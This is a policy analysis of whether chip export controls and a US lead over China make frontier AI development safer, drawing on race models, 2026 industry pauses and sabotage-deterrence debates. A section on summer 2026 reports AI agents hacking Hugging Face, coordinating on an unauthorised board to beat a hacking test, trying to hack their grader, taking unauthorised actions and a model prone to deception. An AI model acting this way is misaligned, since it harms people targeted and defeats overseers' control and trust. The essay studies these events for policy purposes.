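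The controls don't force companies to release open weights. Baidu worked under the same restrictions and kept its models closed for years before it began releasing some of them, as Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* describes. Meta gave away its Llama models although it could buy as many chips as it could afford. Beijing also has its own reasons to favour open weights, including a broader domestic chip industry and the spread of Chinese technical standards to developing countries, according to Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models*.

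Distillation could also produce models that lack the original's safeguards. A company that trains on Claude's answers does not get the separate filters Anthropic runs around Claude, and it may delete refusals from its training data because they make the model less useful. The controls would contribute to this problem, since a shortage of chips makes distillation more attractive. But the company can add refusals later. The Decoder reported an American accusation that Moonshot had distilled an Anthropic model to improve K3, yet K3.1 Pro refused almost every direct request for help with an attack.

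Finally, Chinese regulators may have asked for other things. In CAISI's tests, DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models. This may partly reflect censored training data, but DeepSeek also had legal reasons to control what its models said about politics and much less reason to protect them against jailbreaks. The Future of Life Institute criticises the Chinese companies for "complete passivity" about the dangers of highly advanced AI because they leave the matter to the government.

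Recent policy suggests that the chip controls have not made the Chinese government care more about catching up. According to CNAS (2026), the Commerce Ministry called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their best models, and one option was to prevent public release. In October, the government proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malware. A government that cared only about speed and market share would have little reason to consider either measure.

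### Companies that are behind but have chips

Meta, xAI and Mistral trail the three leading companies, but the controls do not target them. Their average score in the July 2026 index was 0.77, compared with 0.74 for Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek and 2.32 for the three leaders. On this measure, companies that are behind do much worse than the leaders, and being denied chips makes almost no further difference.

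Six companies are too few for a firm conclusion. The reviewers also gave the Chinese companies some credit for Chinese regulation. Without that credit, the Chinese average would be lower, and chip controls could be one reason. But the changes between the two editions don't suggest that the controls have a large effect. DeepSeek's score fell by 0.55, but xAI's fell by 0.52 even though xAI had no shortage of American chips. All three Chinese scores fell after Washington announced that it would allow sales of the H200. The two sets of scores are not fully comparable, however, because the new edition added indicators on military use and safety incidents.

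Naver in South Korea, Cohere in Canada and G42 in the United Arab Emirates have all published safety policies despite being well behind the frontier, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. All three had promised to do so at a summit in Seoul in 2024. Z.ai and Mistral made the same promise but have not published full frameworks. G42 also needed American licences to buy advanced chips, so it had a commercial reason to appear responsible. Chinese companies have less to gain from appearing responsible because Washington has not offered them chips in return for better safety practices.

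Moonshot's change between K3 and K3.1 Pro also counts against the compute explanation. The company was still short of chips and still published its weights, but it deliberately gave up some capability in K3.1 Pro. Public alarm about AI cyberattacks had grown by then, and Beijing was preparing its export controls on hacking tools. Political pressure is a more likely cause than any change in compute, although Moonshot may also have acted on its own concerns.

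The chip controls probably account for a small part of the difference in safety practice, mainly by encouraging open release. Commercial pressure on companies that are behind and the priorities of Chinese regulators seem to matter more.

### How to tell the explanations apart

The best test would compare different risks within the same model. A shortage of compute should weaken most safeguards about equally, whereas regulation should leave gaps where regulators have asked for little. GLM-5.2 was fairly firm against openly malicious cyber requests but weak on biology, which fits the regulatory explanation better. In September 2026, according to Concordia AI, China's AI regulator drew attention to biological risks from AI and to loss of control. If Chinese models released in 2027 refuse many more dangerous biology questions while their developers are still short of chips, regulatory priorities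 were probably the main obstacle. If only the companies with more compute improve, the controls are more likely to be responsible.

China's own tests could help. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* explains that CAICT, a government-affiliated institute, invites companies to submit models and publishes the results. Participation is voluntary, so outside testers should run the same questions on models whose developers didn't submit them.

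Testers could measure the effect of open release by running each Chinese model twice, once from its published weights and once through the company's own service. They could do the same with American open models such as OpenAI's gpt-oss. If most of the difference between the two countries' models disappeared when both ran from the weights alone, American developers' advantage would come mainly from the filters they put around their models.

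Distillation would be harder to isolate, but researchers could compare the safeguards of Moonshot's models from before and after OpenAI and Anthropic cut off its access to their models. Moonshot decided to remove cyber data at about the same time, so biology questions would make a cleaner test.

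## Whether leaders spend their lead on safety

A maintained gap gives the leading companies extra time, but it doesn't make them use that time for testing or alignment. If they spend the whole lead building stronger models, the coalition takes on the drawbacks of excluding China without becoming safer. In Amodei's example, a leader two years ahead spends six months on safety, but chip controls can't force anyone to do this.

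### The nearest rival is at home

A company that wants to stay in first place can delay a model only for as long as its lead over its closest competitor. Suppose OpenAI is one month behind Anthropic and the best Chinese company is seven months behind. Anthropic can hold back a model for one month before OpenAI catches up. If tighter chip controls push the Chinese company back to 24 months behind, Anthropic still has only one month unless OpenAI slows down too.

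Two economic models from 2026 show how companies can race without any foreign threat. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a firm's chance of building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, while safety lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays AGI. As more firms compete, each devotes a larger share of its resources to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

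When there are enough firms, they race even though building AGI has a negative expected value for them. Suppose AGI is worth 10 to the winner, a catastrophe is worth −100 to every firm, and whoever builds AGI has a 20% chance of causing one. Winning is then worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100, or −12, so every firm would prefer that nobody built it. But if a rival will build it anyway, a firm expects −20 if it stays out and −16 if it joins with an even chance of winning. In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda says firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

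In the model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. The extra resources make AGI safer if there are few firms, but more dangerous if there are many. Controls that leave more chips for American companies could therefore improve or reduce safety, depending on how many of those companies are competing.

### Three companies, 18 months or 69

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Gan (2026) estimates how much faster companies develop AI when they race than when a common rule binds them. Gan models three identical companies that start with AI that can automate machine learning engineering and finish when they have AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company chooses what share of its compute to spend on making its AI more capable. Another 5% goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers.

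Safety knowledge accumulates, so a company that takes longer is better prepared for each stage. A catastrophe at any of the three companies ruins them all. But arriving early improves a company's chance of winning a commercial prize, and a one-year head start multiplies its odds against a rival by 2.5.

Suppose one more month of delay by all three companies would reduce the danger enough to raise their expected payoff by 5%. Postponing their profits by a month would lower it by only 0.25%, so they would all gain from a rule that made everyone wait. A company that waited alone would achieve only a third of the reduction in danger, a gain of about 1.7%. It would refuse, because it would lose 0.25% from postponed profits and 2.5% from worse odds of winning the prize. It would wait alone only if the reduction in danger from a month's delay by everyone raised the expected payoff by more than about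 8.3%.

The table gives Gan's results. The common rule sets one research share for every company to maximise their combined payoff.

| Scenario | Compute spent on capability research | Months to finish | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two companies race | 11% | 28 | 53% |
| Three companies race | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Four companies race | 95% | 15 | 81% |
| One of three slows down alone | 0.06%; the others 35% | 69; the others about 20 | 57% |
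| Three follow a common rule, with a delay of at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 | 47% |
| Three follow a common rule, with no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

The rule with a 12-month limit is closest to Anthropic's proposal. If the coalition were 12 months ahead and its companies agreed to use the whole lead for safety, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 47%. If the companies kept racing each other, the chance would stay at 75%, however far behind China was.

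These percentages are not forecasts. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. When Gan starts from 25% instead, a common rule lowers the risk to 4%, so racing adds 21 percentage points of risk, compared with 69 in the main case. Gan also sets the strength of the commercial contest so that the companies choose to use half their compute for capability research. Gan therefore assumes how fast they race and uses the model to work out what would slow them. In the model, each company picks one research share for the whole period, so it cannot slow down when it sees that it is ahead.

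The two models differ on what happens when one company slows down. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors expect competitors to slow down too, provided the commitment is convincing. In Gan's main case, a small slowdown by one company has no effect on the others, and if the prize were smaller, the others would speed up. A large slowdown makes the others slow down somewhat, but achieves only 27% of the risk reduction that a common rule would.

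Gan finds one other way to end the race, which is for every company to publish its findings immediately so that nobody can get ahead. But China could read the findings too, so a coalition that keeps them secret to preserve its gap can't use this remedy. The remaining option is a common rule, which would be an agreement among competitors and could raise antitrust problems.

Waiting for a bigger lead may also make a slowdown less likely. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader pauses and lets its rival catch up if its AI is only a little ahead of safety knowledge, but races forever if its AI is far ahead of that knowledge. If American companies extend their lead by building faster than safety research advances, they could end up so far ahead of safety knowledge that, according to the model, they would never pause.

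### What the leaders did in the summer of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during an internal test. METR, an independent evaluation group, investigated and found that roughly 700 agents had attacked the company over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI had not authorised, trying to work out how to get past a common hacking test. Amodei said the agents also tried to hack the system that graded them.

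OpenAI then slowed some of its work. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on the latest models OpenAI meant to release. OpenAI also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. Its new monitoring uses about 20% as much compute as the activity it monitors, a substantial amount for a company short of chips. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Fortune, 2026) notes that OpenAI's own safety policy required a pause once a model called Astra reached the "Critical" level of cyber risk.

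Anthropic at first said that its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Two weeks later, it disclosed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents of its own. In one, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a British government test. Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026) adds that Anthropic had moved about 150 product engineers to security work, starting in April.

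OpenAI halted training again in late September, after its agents acted in unexpected ways on US government websites. On 28 September it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, for safety reasons (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model was more prone to deception than earlier ones and more likely to exceed its instructions. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, reports that some users promised to switch to Anthropic, and warns that Google, SpaceXAI and Meta have strong reasons to release their models despite safety concerns.

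These decisions show that leading companies will sometimes give up time and money for safety. But even if OpenAI's two-week pause had stopped all its progress, it would have used only 5% to 8% of an American lead of six to nine months, compared with 25% in Amodei's example. In its account of the August pause, OpenAI cites the Hugging Face attack and Astra's hacking ability as its reasons and mentions neither China nor the size of the American lead. The companies were mostly reacting to failures, and they might have paused even with a smaller lead.

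Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, called the pauses a good first step but told Nolan that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing", not "ad hoc decisions to slow down". More than 1,100 employees of four leading companies had already asked the US government to help build a way to slow AI development if necessary. Gan's model would lead one to expect this from people who want to slow down but not alone.

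### Outside evaluators and what they can see

In September 2026, Anthropic committed to the first step of Amodei's plan, giving outside evaluators employee-level access, regardless of what its competitors did. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety promises, report incidents and help assess how it trained its models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. By November, according to Amodei, they had started work. The evaluators make it harder for Anthropic to claim safety work it hasn't done, but they don't limit how fast it builds models.

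METR's October 2026 review suggests why outside checks are necessary. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour. METR's best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. METR also concluded, from material that Anthropic withheld from the public version, that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

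Anthropic is both the leading corporate advocate of the maintained gap and the company with the highest score in the AI Safety Index. If its models are low-risk mainly because their capabilities are limited, each advance removes some of that protection, and Anthropic would have to improve its safeguards faster than its models just to keep the risk from rising.

### Audits without a speed limit

On 29 September 2026, the day after OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to put in place internal controls on its models' capabilities and alignment, a team to make sure the controls work, an independent outside auditor and an independent board committee to oversee the results.

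Reuters reported on 3 December that the companies had agreed to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by 31 December. They also have to produce minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. Because neither deadline has passed, nobody can yet tell how thorough the audits will be. The accord is voluntary, sets no penalties and doesn't require companies to publish the results.

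Gan finds that the accord would not slow the race, because it leaves each company free to choose how much compute to use on capabilities. It could still reduce the danger by encouraging more safety work. If every company raised its safety share from 5% of compute to 25%, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 54%. The companies would respond to the lower risk by raising capability research from 50% of their compute to 75%. With the same safety share and a common rule on research, the chance of catastrophe would be about 4%.

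The model may underestimate the accord because it leaves out how a company might respond to an audit. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after poor results on its own alignment tests, and an outside auditor might find similar problems elsewhere. But a company that discovers a fault in its model while its rivals are releasing theirs has a strong reason to find the quickest acceptable fix.

### Officials who are ahead and still in a hurry

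A government could impose the common rule that companies cannot manage alone, and a lead over China is supposed to make it more willing to do so. But Trump was claiming an American lead when he said "whoever wins AI wins", which suggests the opposite. *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reports that he accepted the need for some regulation but blamed warnings about AI on "negative forces".

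He cited the lead again two weeks later, after Xi Jinping's visit to Washington. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) quotes him as saying that the United States was "leading China by a lot" and would not be "putting on brakes". He signed the accord a few days later, so he was willing to support audits but not a limit on speed. We cannot tell from his remarks what he would have done with a smaller lead.

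### Four years with the only atomic bombs

The United States had a much larger lead in nuclear weapons from August 1945 until the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. In July 1949, the CIA still thought mid-1953 was the most likely date for a Soviet bomb, so American leaders believed they had years left.

They used part of that time to negotiate over the Baruch Plan, but the United States kept making bombs during the talks. In July 1946 it exploded two at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. The second contaminated the target ships so badly that the government cancelled a third test.

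The American programme became more careful in some ways. In March 1946, the Hanford plant shut down one of its three plutonium reactors for more than two years, to keep it in reserve while swelling graphite threatened the others. It also stored used fuel for longer before dissolving it. Its releases of radioactive iodine fell from about 20,000 terabecquerels in 1945 to under 100 in 1948. The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that took over the programme in 1947, created a reactor safety committee under the physicist Edward Teller and chose a remote site in Idaho for testing reactors. In 1948, President Truman refused to give the armed forces custody of the bombs.

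The lead was only one reason for this restraint, since the war had also ended, the army had shrunk and uranium was scarce. The restraint did not extend to the number of weapons. The United States had about 13 bombs in 1947, 50 in 1948 and 170 in 1949. The stockpile grew because relations with Moscow had worsened and new designs made better use of scarce material. Most of this growth came before the Americans knew that their monopoly was over.

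Their behaviour changed quickly after the Soviet test. In December 1949, Hanford dissolved fuel that had cooled for only about 16 days so that the Air Force could practise detecting Soviet plutonium plants. This released roughly 300 terabecquerels of iodine, several times the total for 1948. The commission's scientific advisers, led by Robert Oppenheimer, unanimously opposed a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb. But in January 1950, Truman asked whether the Russians could build one, was told they could, and ordered the work to go ahead. In March 1954, an American hydrogen bomb exploded with more than twice the expected force, and its fallout injured Marshall Islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

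The American nuclear lead is better evidence for maintaining a capability gap than anything that happened in 2026. Apart from some talk of preventive war, the United States took more care while it was far ahead, and it hurried when the Soviet Union drew closer. But it had one government programme, with no private companies competing to reach the market first. A coalition that wanted the same benefit from an AI lead would probably have to restrain its own companies as well as China's.

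### Watching the lead grow or shrink

Supporters of a maintained gap can reply that the present lead is too short to test their claim. Anthropic wants a lead of 12 to 24 months, and a company that expects a Chinese rival to match it within six to nine months has little time to spare. That is a fair point about China, but it doesn't explain why a longer lead would stop American companies from racing each other. The reply would also be more convincing if the companies said in advance how they would use the extra months. Anthropic could promise, for example, to add one month of testing for every four months the American lead grows.

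The lead will probably change size in 2027, because the November chip rule may widen it and a strong new Chinese model could narrow it. The accord's auditors could record what share of its compute each company spends on safety and how long it tests a finished model before release. If both figures rose as China fell further behind and dropped as it caught up, the lead would be leading companies to do more safety work. If they instead rose and fell with the gap between the top two American companies, domestic competition would matter more. Safety spending per model would be a poor measure, because more capable models need more testing even if the company is no more cautious.

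Accidents could also mislead researchers, because another attack like the one on Hugging Face would cause delays whatever the gap with China. Researchers should therefore compare models that had similar test results. For example, they could ask whether companies were more likely to shelve a model like GPT-6.1 Astra when the nearest Chinese model was a year behind than when it was three months behind.

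Regulation would be the hardest measure to interpret, because elections and public opinion also affect it. A safety law passed while the lead was growing would not be enough to show that the lead helped it pass. It would be stronger evidence if members of Congress who had opposed limits because of China changed their minds as the lead grew. If they instead cited the larger lead as a reason to keep going, as Trump has, the bigger gap would be making safety rules harder to pass.

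## Whether excluded states would let the gap stand

A lead gives a coalition time to work on safety only while the excluded state lets the lead stand. That state may give up, bargain or gamble on a risky system of its own, but it may also use force or sabotage to wreck the leader's programme before the gap becomes permanent. This would be a preventive attack, one that a state makes now because it expects the balance of power to worsen later. Some strategists think this threat limits how large a gap a coalition can keep, because a rival will tolerate a modest lead but will act to stop a decisive one.

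### Why a declining state might fight now

War destroys things that both sides want, so both would usually prefer some settlement to fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, gave two main reasons why rational governments may still fail to reach one. Each side knows its own strength and resolve better than its rival does, and has reason to exaggerate them. A side may also be unable to convince its rival that it will keep the bargain later, which political scientists call a commitment problem.

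Suppose two states dispute a prize worth 100. The excluded state would have a 40% chance of winning it in a war today, but only a 10% chance in a few years, because its rival is pulling ahead. Fighting now is worth 40 minus its losses from fighting. If it waits, it can expect a settlement worth about 10, reflecting its weaker position. It therefore prefers to fight now if those losses would be less than 30. The leader would promise it 40 permanently to avoid a war, but the excluded state knows that once the leader is strong enough, nothing will stop it from cutting that share to 10.

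Giving the excluded state a larger share in advance can solve the problem if power shifts slowly. Suppose the prize yields 1 a year for ten years and a war would do the excluded state damage worth 1. If it has a 40% chance of winning now, fighting is worth 40% of 10, minus 1, or 3. If that chance falls to 10% after the first year, the most it can count on without fighting is all of the first year's yield and a tenth of each later year's, or 1.9 in total, so it fights. If the chance instead falls evenly from 40% to 10% over the ten years, yearly shares that match its strength add up to 2.5. Giving it all of the first year's yield raises the total to 3.1, slightly more than it would get from war.

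Powell (2006) showed that the same mechanism operates in preventive wars, in attacks by states that gain from striking first, and in disputes over things that affect future bargaining power. Advanced chips affect that power because a state that gives way on them today will be weaker in the next dispute.

*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's theory to the period before one state develops superintelligence and finds a significant risk of war, mainly because of the commitment problem. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, adds in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that the Cold War rivals had years to develop hotlines, doctrines and regular contacts between their armed forces. He thinks AI could change the strategic situation within weeks or months.

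### Mutual sabotage

Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (a former chief executive of Google) and Alexandr Wang (founder of the data company Scale AI) base the strategy in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) on this danger. They expect powerful states to threaten to sabotage each other's most dangerous AI projects. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could attack the other and survive.

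The main worry is an "intelligence recursion", meaning recursive self-improvement with no people involved. A country that began one a few months ahead of its rivals might finish far ahead of them or lose control of what it had built, and either outcome would threaten them. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that states can act on that fear. Frontier data centres are too large and hot to hide easily underground, most AI companies have weak security, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

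The saboteur would start with mild measures and escalate only if the rival carried on. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction (2025)* lists espionage, then cyberattacks, tampering with models and, in extreme cases, the destruction of data centres or chip supply chains. Delaney describes a more detailed sequence in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*. China might hire American criminals to cut fibre-optic cables, then kill leading researchers, then fire missiles at data centres. The last step would be to set off nuclear weapons high above the United States, which would wreck electronics across the country.

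MAIM works by disabling a project before it succeeds, unlike mutual assured destruction, which threatens punishment after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They want states to tell each other which activities would provoke sabotage, to accept inspections of data centres, and to avoid protecting their AI projects so heavily that rivals suspect a bid for dominance.

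The strategy includes keeping advanced chips from spreading, and TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a shorter version of the argument, presents MAIM as a way to "maintain strategic advantage". But *Superintelligence Strategy* also predicts that superpowers "will not accept a large disadvantage in AI capabilities". A coalition that followed this advice would keep China behind, but not too far behind, and nobody has said how many months would be too many. If the theory is right, the lead in Anthropic's favourable scenario, which is 12 to 24 months and still growing, looks large enough to provoke sabotage.

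The speed limit that Amodei wants in American law could make a lead less provocative, because it would forbid a full recursion, which is what Hendrycks and Khoja most want to deter. A coalition that obeyed the limit could still stay a year ahead. But China would need a way to check that the coalition was obeying it, and Amodei would leave coordination with authoritarian governments until last.

### Seeing the danger and knowing where it starts

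Delaney and Peter Wildeford set out the best-known objections in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (April 2025). They point out that a government can see missiles coming but may not be able to tell how dangerous a rival's AI is, even if it can see the data centre. This is also the main criticism in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025).

Mistakes would be common even with good spies. Suppose that one in 20 of a rival's large projects is a dangerous recursion, and that intelligence services recognise 90% of the dangerous ones but wrongly flag 10% of the others. Out of 1,000 projects, they would flag 45 of the 50 dangerous ones and 95 of the 950 harmless ones. If a government attacked every flagged project, about two-thirds of its targets would be harmless.

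Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, whether or not states adopt MAIM, and that their inspection proposals would improve visibility. The first point is fair, but it also means that sabotage is least reliable in a secretive, hostile race, where states would most want to use it. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr fears that each side would watch the other with near paranoia, creating a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

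A second objection is that AI development has no clear red line. The United States could add compute and automate research a little at a time, without giving China an obvious moment to act. Hendrycks and Khoja propose full recursion as the line. They add that a threat can work even if the line is imprecise. Washington has never said exactly what would trigger a nuclear response, they note, yet no rival has used a cyberattack to take down the American power grid.

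The comparison with the power grid is only partly convincing. An attacker that blacks out a country knows it has done something drastic, while a company that lets AI do 60% of its research instead of 50% may see nothing unusual in that. A government would probably recognise a fully automated laboratory, but it might want to act well before that. David Abecassis, another critic, thinks a recursion could be over in days or weeks, too fast for a rival to respond, while Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections range from months to years.

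### Secret attacks and scattered data centres

In nuclear deterrence, a state has to know who attacked it so that it can retaliate. Wildeford and Delaney object that the victim of an AI-related attack may never learn who was responsible. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM does not depend on retaliation, so it works even if nobody can identify the saboteur.

That defends the theory but makes the situation more dangerous, since a state that expects to stay anonymous has less reason to hold back. Karl Mueller of RAND, writing in the Perry World House collection, notes that retaliatory threats may do little to deter such a state. Secrecy also conflicts with escalating step by step. If a training run fails and its owners blame a software bug, they learn nothing about what their rival will tolerate. If they suspect sabotage but blame the wrong country, they may retaliate against it.

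Sabotage might also fail. Developers could spread their work over many sites, move it underground or rebuild what they lose. Mazarr says neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that protecting these sites would take time and money away from research, which would itself slow the race.

Even a partial attack could matter. If research speed grows with the square root of compute, as Parrack's estimate roughly implies, a company that lost three-quarters of its chips would work at half speed. If replacing them took a year, the company would lose six months of progress. That would cancel a six-month lead but only half of a 12-month lead, so a larger gap would be both more provocative and harder to close by sabotage.

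The strongest objection, from Mazarr, Mueller and their colleague Iskander Rehman, is that a state that stops its programme to avoid sabotage loses it anyway, so it might as well carry on and hope the attack fails. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that sabotage could target the riskiest methods, which would push a determined rival towards safer ones. If the threat covered only recursion, the rival could still build ordinary AI and would have something to lose by ignoring the warning. China would have no such reason for restraint if it faced both sabotage and a permanent ban on chips.

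### A one-in-four chance

Delaney later estimated how likely the theory is to hold if the United States races to superintelligence alone. Delaney gives a 70% chance that China would expect this to leave it almost powerless, a 60% chance that it would then delay the American programme by at least six months through sabotage, and a 60% chance that the United States would then back down instead of risking a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that all three happen.

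The same figures give a 17% chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China attacks and the United States refuses to back down. They are one researcher's guesses, and the three steps are not independent, because China would be less likely to attack if it expected the United States to fight. But the figures show that the conditions under which sabotage would work as a deterrent are close to those that would start a war.

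China may not see the danger in time. Delaney notes that many influential people there doubt that today's kind of AI will ever become superintelligent. Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers to dismiss the idea as science fiction until they have concrete evidence. Mueller also suggests that China might be happy for the Americans to build superintelligence first if it expected to copy the technology and use it better.

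Even if sabotage delayed AI development, it might not make AI safer. Delaney suggests that China could insert hidden faults into American models, or claim to have done so, so that the US armed forces would not trust them. A company would then have to look for deliberate faults as well as accidental ones. Some measures that would make MAIM more stable also conflict with ordinary security. Delaney lists one option for supporters of MAIM, which is to keep companies below the strongest level of protection so that rivals can see what they are doing. This would also make the companies' models easier to steal.

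Mazarr would have both countries promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, while each protects its data centres and avoids falling far behind. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also favour making the AI industry harder to disrupt, whoever is ahead. These ideas would suit two countries that are nearly level. If a gap were maintained, better protection for the leader's data centres would remove one of the excluded state's few ways to limit the lead, so China would give up more than the United States by promising not to attack.

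### Leaders that struck, or thought about it

In the nuclear age, the states that considered preventive attacks were mostly ahead of their rivals. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, wrote soon after the Second World War that a "ruthlessly realistic" United States would destroy any unfriendly country's attempt to build atomic weapons. In August 1950, a year after the first Soviet test, the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, suggested in a speech starting a war to compel peace, and the Truman administration disowned the speech. A few days later, the Air Force suspended the head of its war college, Orvil Anderson, for telling a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet bomb sites in a week.

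The US government had already rejected a surprise attack on the Soviet Union. NSC 68, a secret policy paper of April 1950, warned that such an attack would probably not defeat the Soviets, whose army could still overrun much of Western Europe, and that many Americans would find it morally repugnant.

Washington came closer to attacking China. William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson reconstructed the debate from declassified records in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*. In July 1963, President Kennedy told his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether Khrushchev would act against China's nuclear programme or accept American action. Khrushchev wasn't interested. Officials also discussed sabotage by commandos from Taiwan. But a State Department study by Robert Johnson argued that a Chinese bomb would change the balance too little to justify the risks. In September 1964,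 President Johnson's senior advisers agreed that they would rather let China test a bomb than attack it unprovoked, and China tested one on 16 October.

The Americans also misunderstood the programme they were thinking of attacking. They expected the first Chinese bomb to use plutonium and suspected that a site at Baotou was producing it. The bomb used enriched uranium from Lanzhou, so destroying the Baotou site would not have stopped the test. Five years later, during border fighting with China, a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how the United States would react to a Soviet attack on Chinese nuclear sites, but the Soviet Union did not attack either.

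On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that Iraq had not yet started. Israel already had nuclear weapons and Iraq had none. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer found in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that Iraq had been drifting towards the option of a bomb but had no organised weapons programme. The reactor was also poorly suited to making plutonium for weapons, and French technicians and international inspectors would have been watching it. After the attack, Saddam Hussein began a larger secret programme based on enriching uranium. It was slow and wasteful, but a decade later Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb when the 1991 Gulf War and the inspections that followed ended the work.

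The attack therefore seems to have delayed one route to a bomb and made Iraq much more determined to find another. A Chinese attack on American data centres could similarly destroy a year's worth of chips but persuade Congress to pay for a hidden military programme, with none of the outside evaluators that companies now let in.

The United States, the Soviet Union and Israel were all ahead of the states they considered attacking, whereas MAIM theory mostly concerns attacks by the lagging state. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash, examines both kinds of attack. Another version of the study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, concludes that war is unlikely but that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on artificial general intelligence than to prevent one. A coalition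 with such a system might be tempted to destroy a Chinese project that was about to match it. The TIME article proposes that the United States warn rivals that any project aimed at superintelligence will provoke retaliation, which in practice means the leader would defend its lead by force.

Japan in 1941 is the best example of an excluded state that struck first. In July, the United States froze Japanese assets, which in effect cut off most of Japan's oil. Congress had already approved a much larger fleet. Japanese naval planners estimated that their fleet was about 70% as strong as the American one in late 1941 and would be only 30% as strong by 1944. They had no good prospect of winning a long war, but they thought their chances would only get worse. The case fits Fearon's theory closely and shows that denial can help cause an attack. But the Japanese army's war in China had led to the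 embargo, and the United States had no nuclear weapons to deter Japan.

### Whether superiority matters once both sides can retaliate

China and the United States can each destroy the other's cities, which makes a direct attack far riskier than it was for Israel in 1981. This may also make an American lead in AI less frightening to China. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in the 1980s that nuclear superiority adds little once each side can absorb a first strike and still retaliate. Kroenig disagrees. In a 2013 study of 52 cases in which a state faced a nuclear-armed opponent in a crisis, he found that the state with more nuclear weapons was more likely to get its way. He reasons that such a state expects to suffer less in a war and so is willing to run a higher risk of one.

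A simple formula shows when each of them would be right. Suppose a state gains V if it stands firm and its opponent backs down, loses C if there is a nuclear war, and gets nothing if it backs down itself. It should stand firm if the chance of war is below V ÷ (V + C).

| Gain if the opponent backs down | Loss in a nuclear war | Highest chance of war worth accepting |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 9% |
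| 10 | 90 | 10% |
| 10 | 50 | 17% |
| 40 | 100 | 29% |

If superiority only reduces the damage from 100 to 90, it makes almost no difference, as Jervis would expect. If it halves the damage, the superior state can accept nearly twice the risk, as Kroenig would expect. But a state that cares four times as much about the dispute will accept more risk than the superior state in either case. Fuhrmann and Todd Sechser found in 2013 that nuclear-armed states were no better than others at using threats to make opponents give something up. There have been few nuclear crises, so the results depend heavily on which ones researchers include and how they decide who won.

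Fearon, whose 1995 article explains why a declining state might attack, thinks AI is unlikely to create that situation between nuclear powers. In his chapter for Perry World House, he compares a nuclear crisis to an auction, which the side willing to run the greater risk wins, rather than a wrestling match, which the stronger side wins. North Korea has 7% of America's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. In the earlier example, a nuclear arsenal would prevent the drop in the excluded state's prospects from 40% to 10%, so the state would have little reason to fight early.

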